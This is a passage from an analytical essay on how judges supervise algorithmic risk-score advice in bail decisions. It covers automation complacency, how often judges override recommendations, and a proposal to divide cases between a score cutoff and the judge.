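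Judges may get worse at supervising algorithmic advice with practice. In other fields, people who monitor an automated system that is usually right become less alert, especially while doing other work, and they can miss conflicting evidence even when looking straight at it. They also lose skills they no longer use. Most of this research concerns pilots, drivers and doctors, so applying it to judges is an inference.

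The critics' most important point is that a court may accept as "advice" an unreliable program that it would never let decide cases, because it expects a judge to catch the errors. If the judge doesn't catch them, the court ends up using a tool that it would have rejected on its merits, and the judge takes the blame. The Council on Criminal Justice's framework is open to this objection. Its screening questions flag systems that make decisions about liberty without the possibility of substantial human review, so adding a human reviewer is one way to pass.

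The evidence from courts suggests that judges do not simply approve the recommendations they receive. The Dane County commissioner departed from about a quarter of the recommendations he saw. In Virginia, judges denied the recommended alternative to most low-risk offenders and gave alternatives to 23 per cent of those whom the instrument rated higher risk. Harris County's judges rejected as many as 66 per cent of the pretrial office's recommendations for release. A brief for the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms built on risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates. Virginia's judges also seem to have relied on the scores less over time, the opposite of what one would expect from research on automation.

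This answers the claim that advice soon turns into delegation, at least for risk scores, but not the point about adoption. Frequent overrides protect defendants only if judges override the right recommendations, and most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did not. A judge who ignores the scores altogether isn't supervising them either. Judges can also set scores aside easily, so the evidence may not hold for AI-written drafts.

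Ben Green, who ran the 2019 experiments with Chen, has proposed that agencies publish a written justification before adopting an algorithm for important decisions. The justification would have to include evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the agency would have to submit it to public review. A court would therefore have to show that judges' review of the algorithm's advice is effective.

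### A clean division of tasks in a bail court

The critics prefer to make either the judge or the software responsible for each task. Software can easily take over tasks that never needed a judge, such as retrieving criminal records, transcribing hearings and sending reminders of court dates, provided that somebody has tested how well it does them.

Deciding who goes free is harder to divide between the algorithm and the judge, but one possibility is to divide the cases. The legislature would set a cutoff score, and everyone scoring below it would go home without a hearing, unless the charge was on a list of exceptions or the prosecutor asked for a hearing because of, say, a threat to a witness. The judge would decide all the other cases without seeing a score, so the algorithm could release people but never detain them.

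If the rule released 18 of the 30 people on an afternoon's list, a judge who now has five minutes for each case would have twelve and a half for each of the remaining 12. Responsibility would also be clearer, because the legislature would answer for the cutoff and the judge for the detentions. Nobody could defend a poor tool by saying a judge was supposed to correct it. The county would need much stronger evidence about the tool than it needs when the tool only advises, since no judge would look at most of the releases.

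If judges and algorithms make different mistakes, this division would lose the benefit of a second opinion, because only one of them would decide each case. The judge would also have no statistical help with the riskiest defendants, the group that gave the New York judges the most trouble. The court could not keep the judge completely unaware of the algorithm's assessment, because a judge who knows the cutoff also knows that most of the people who still get a hearing scored above it.
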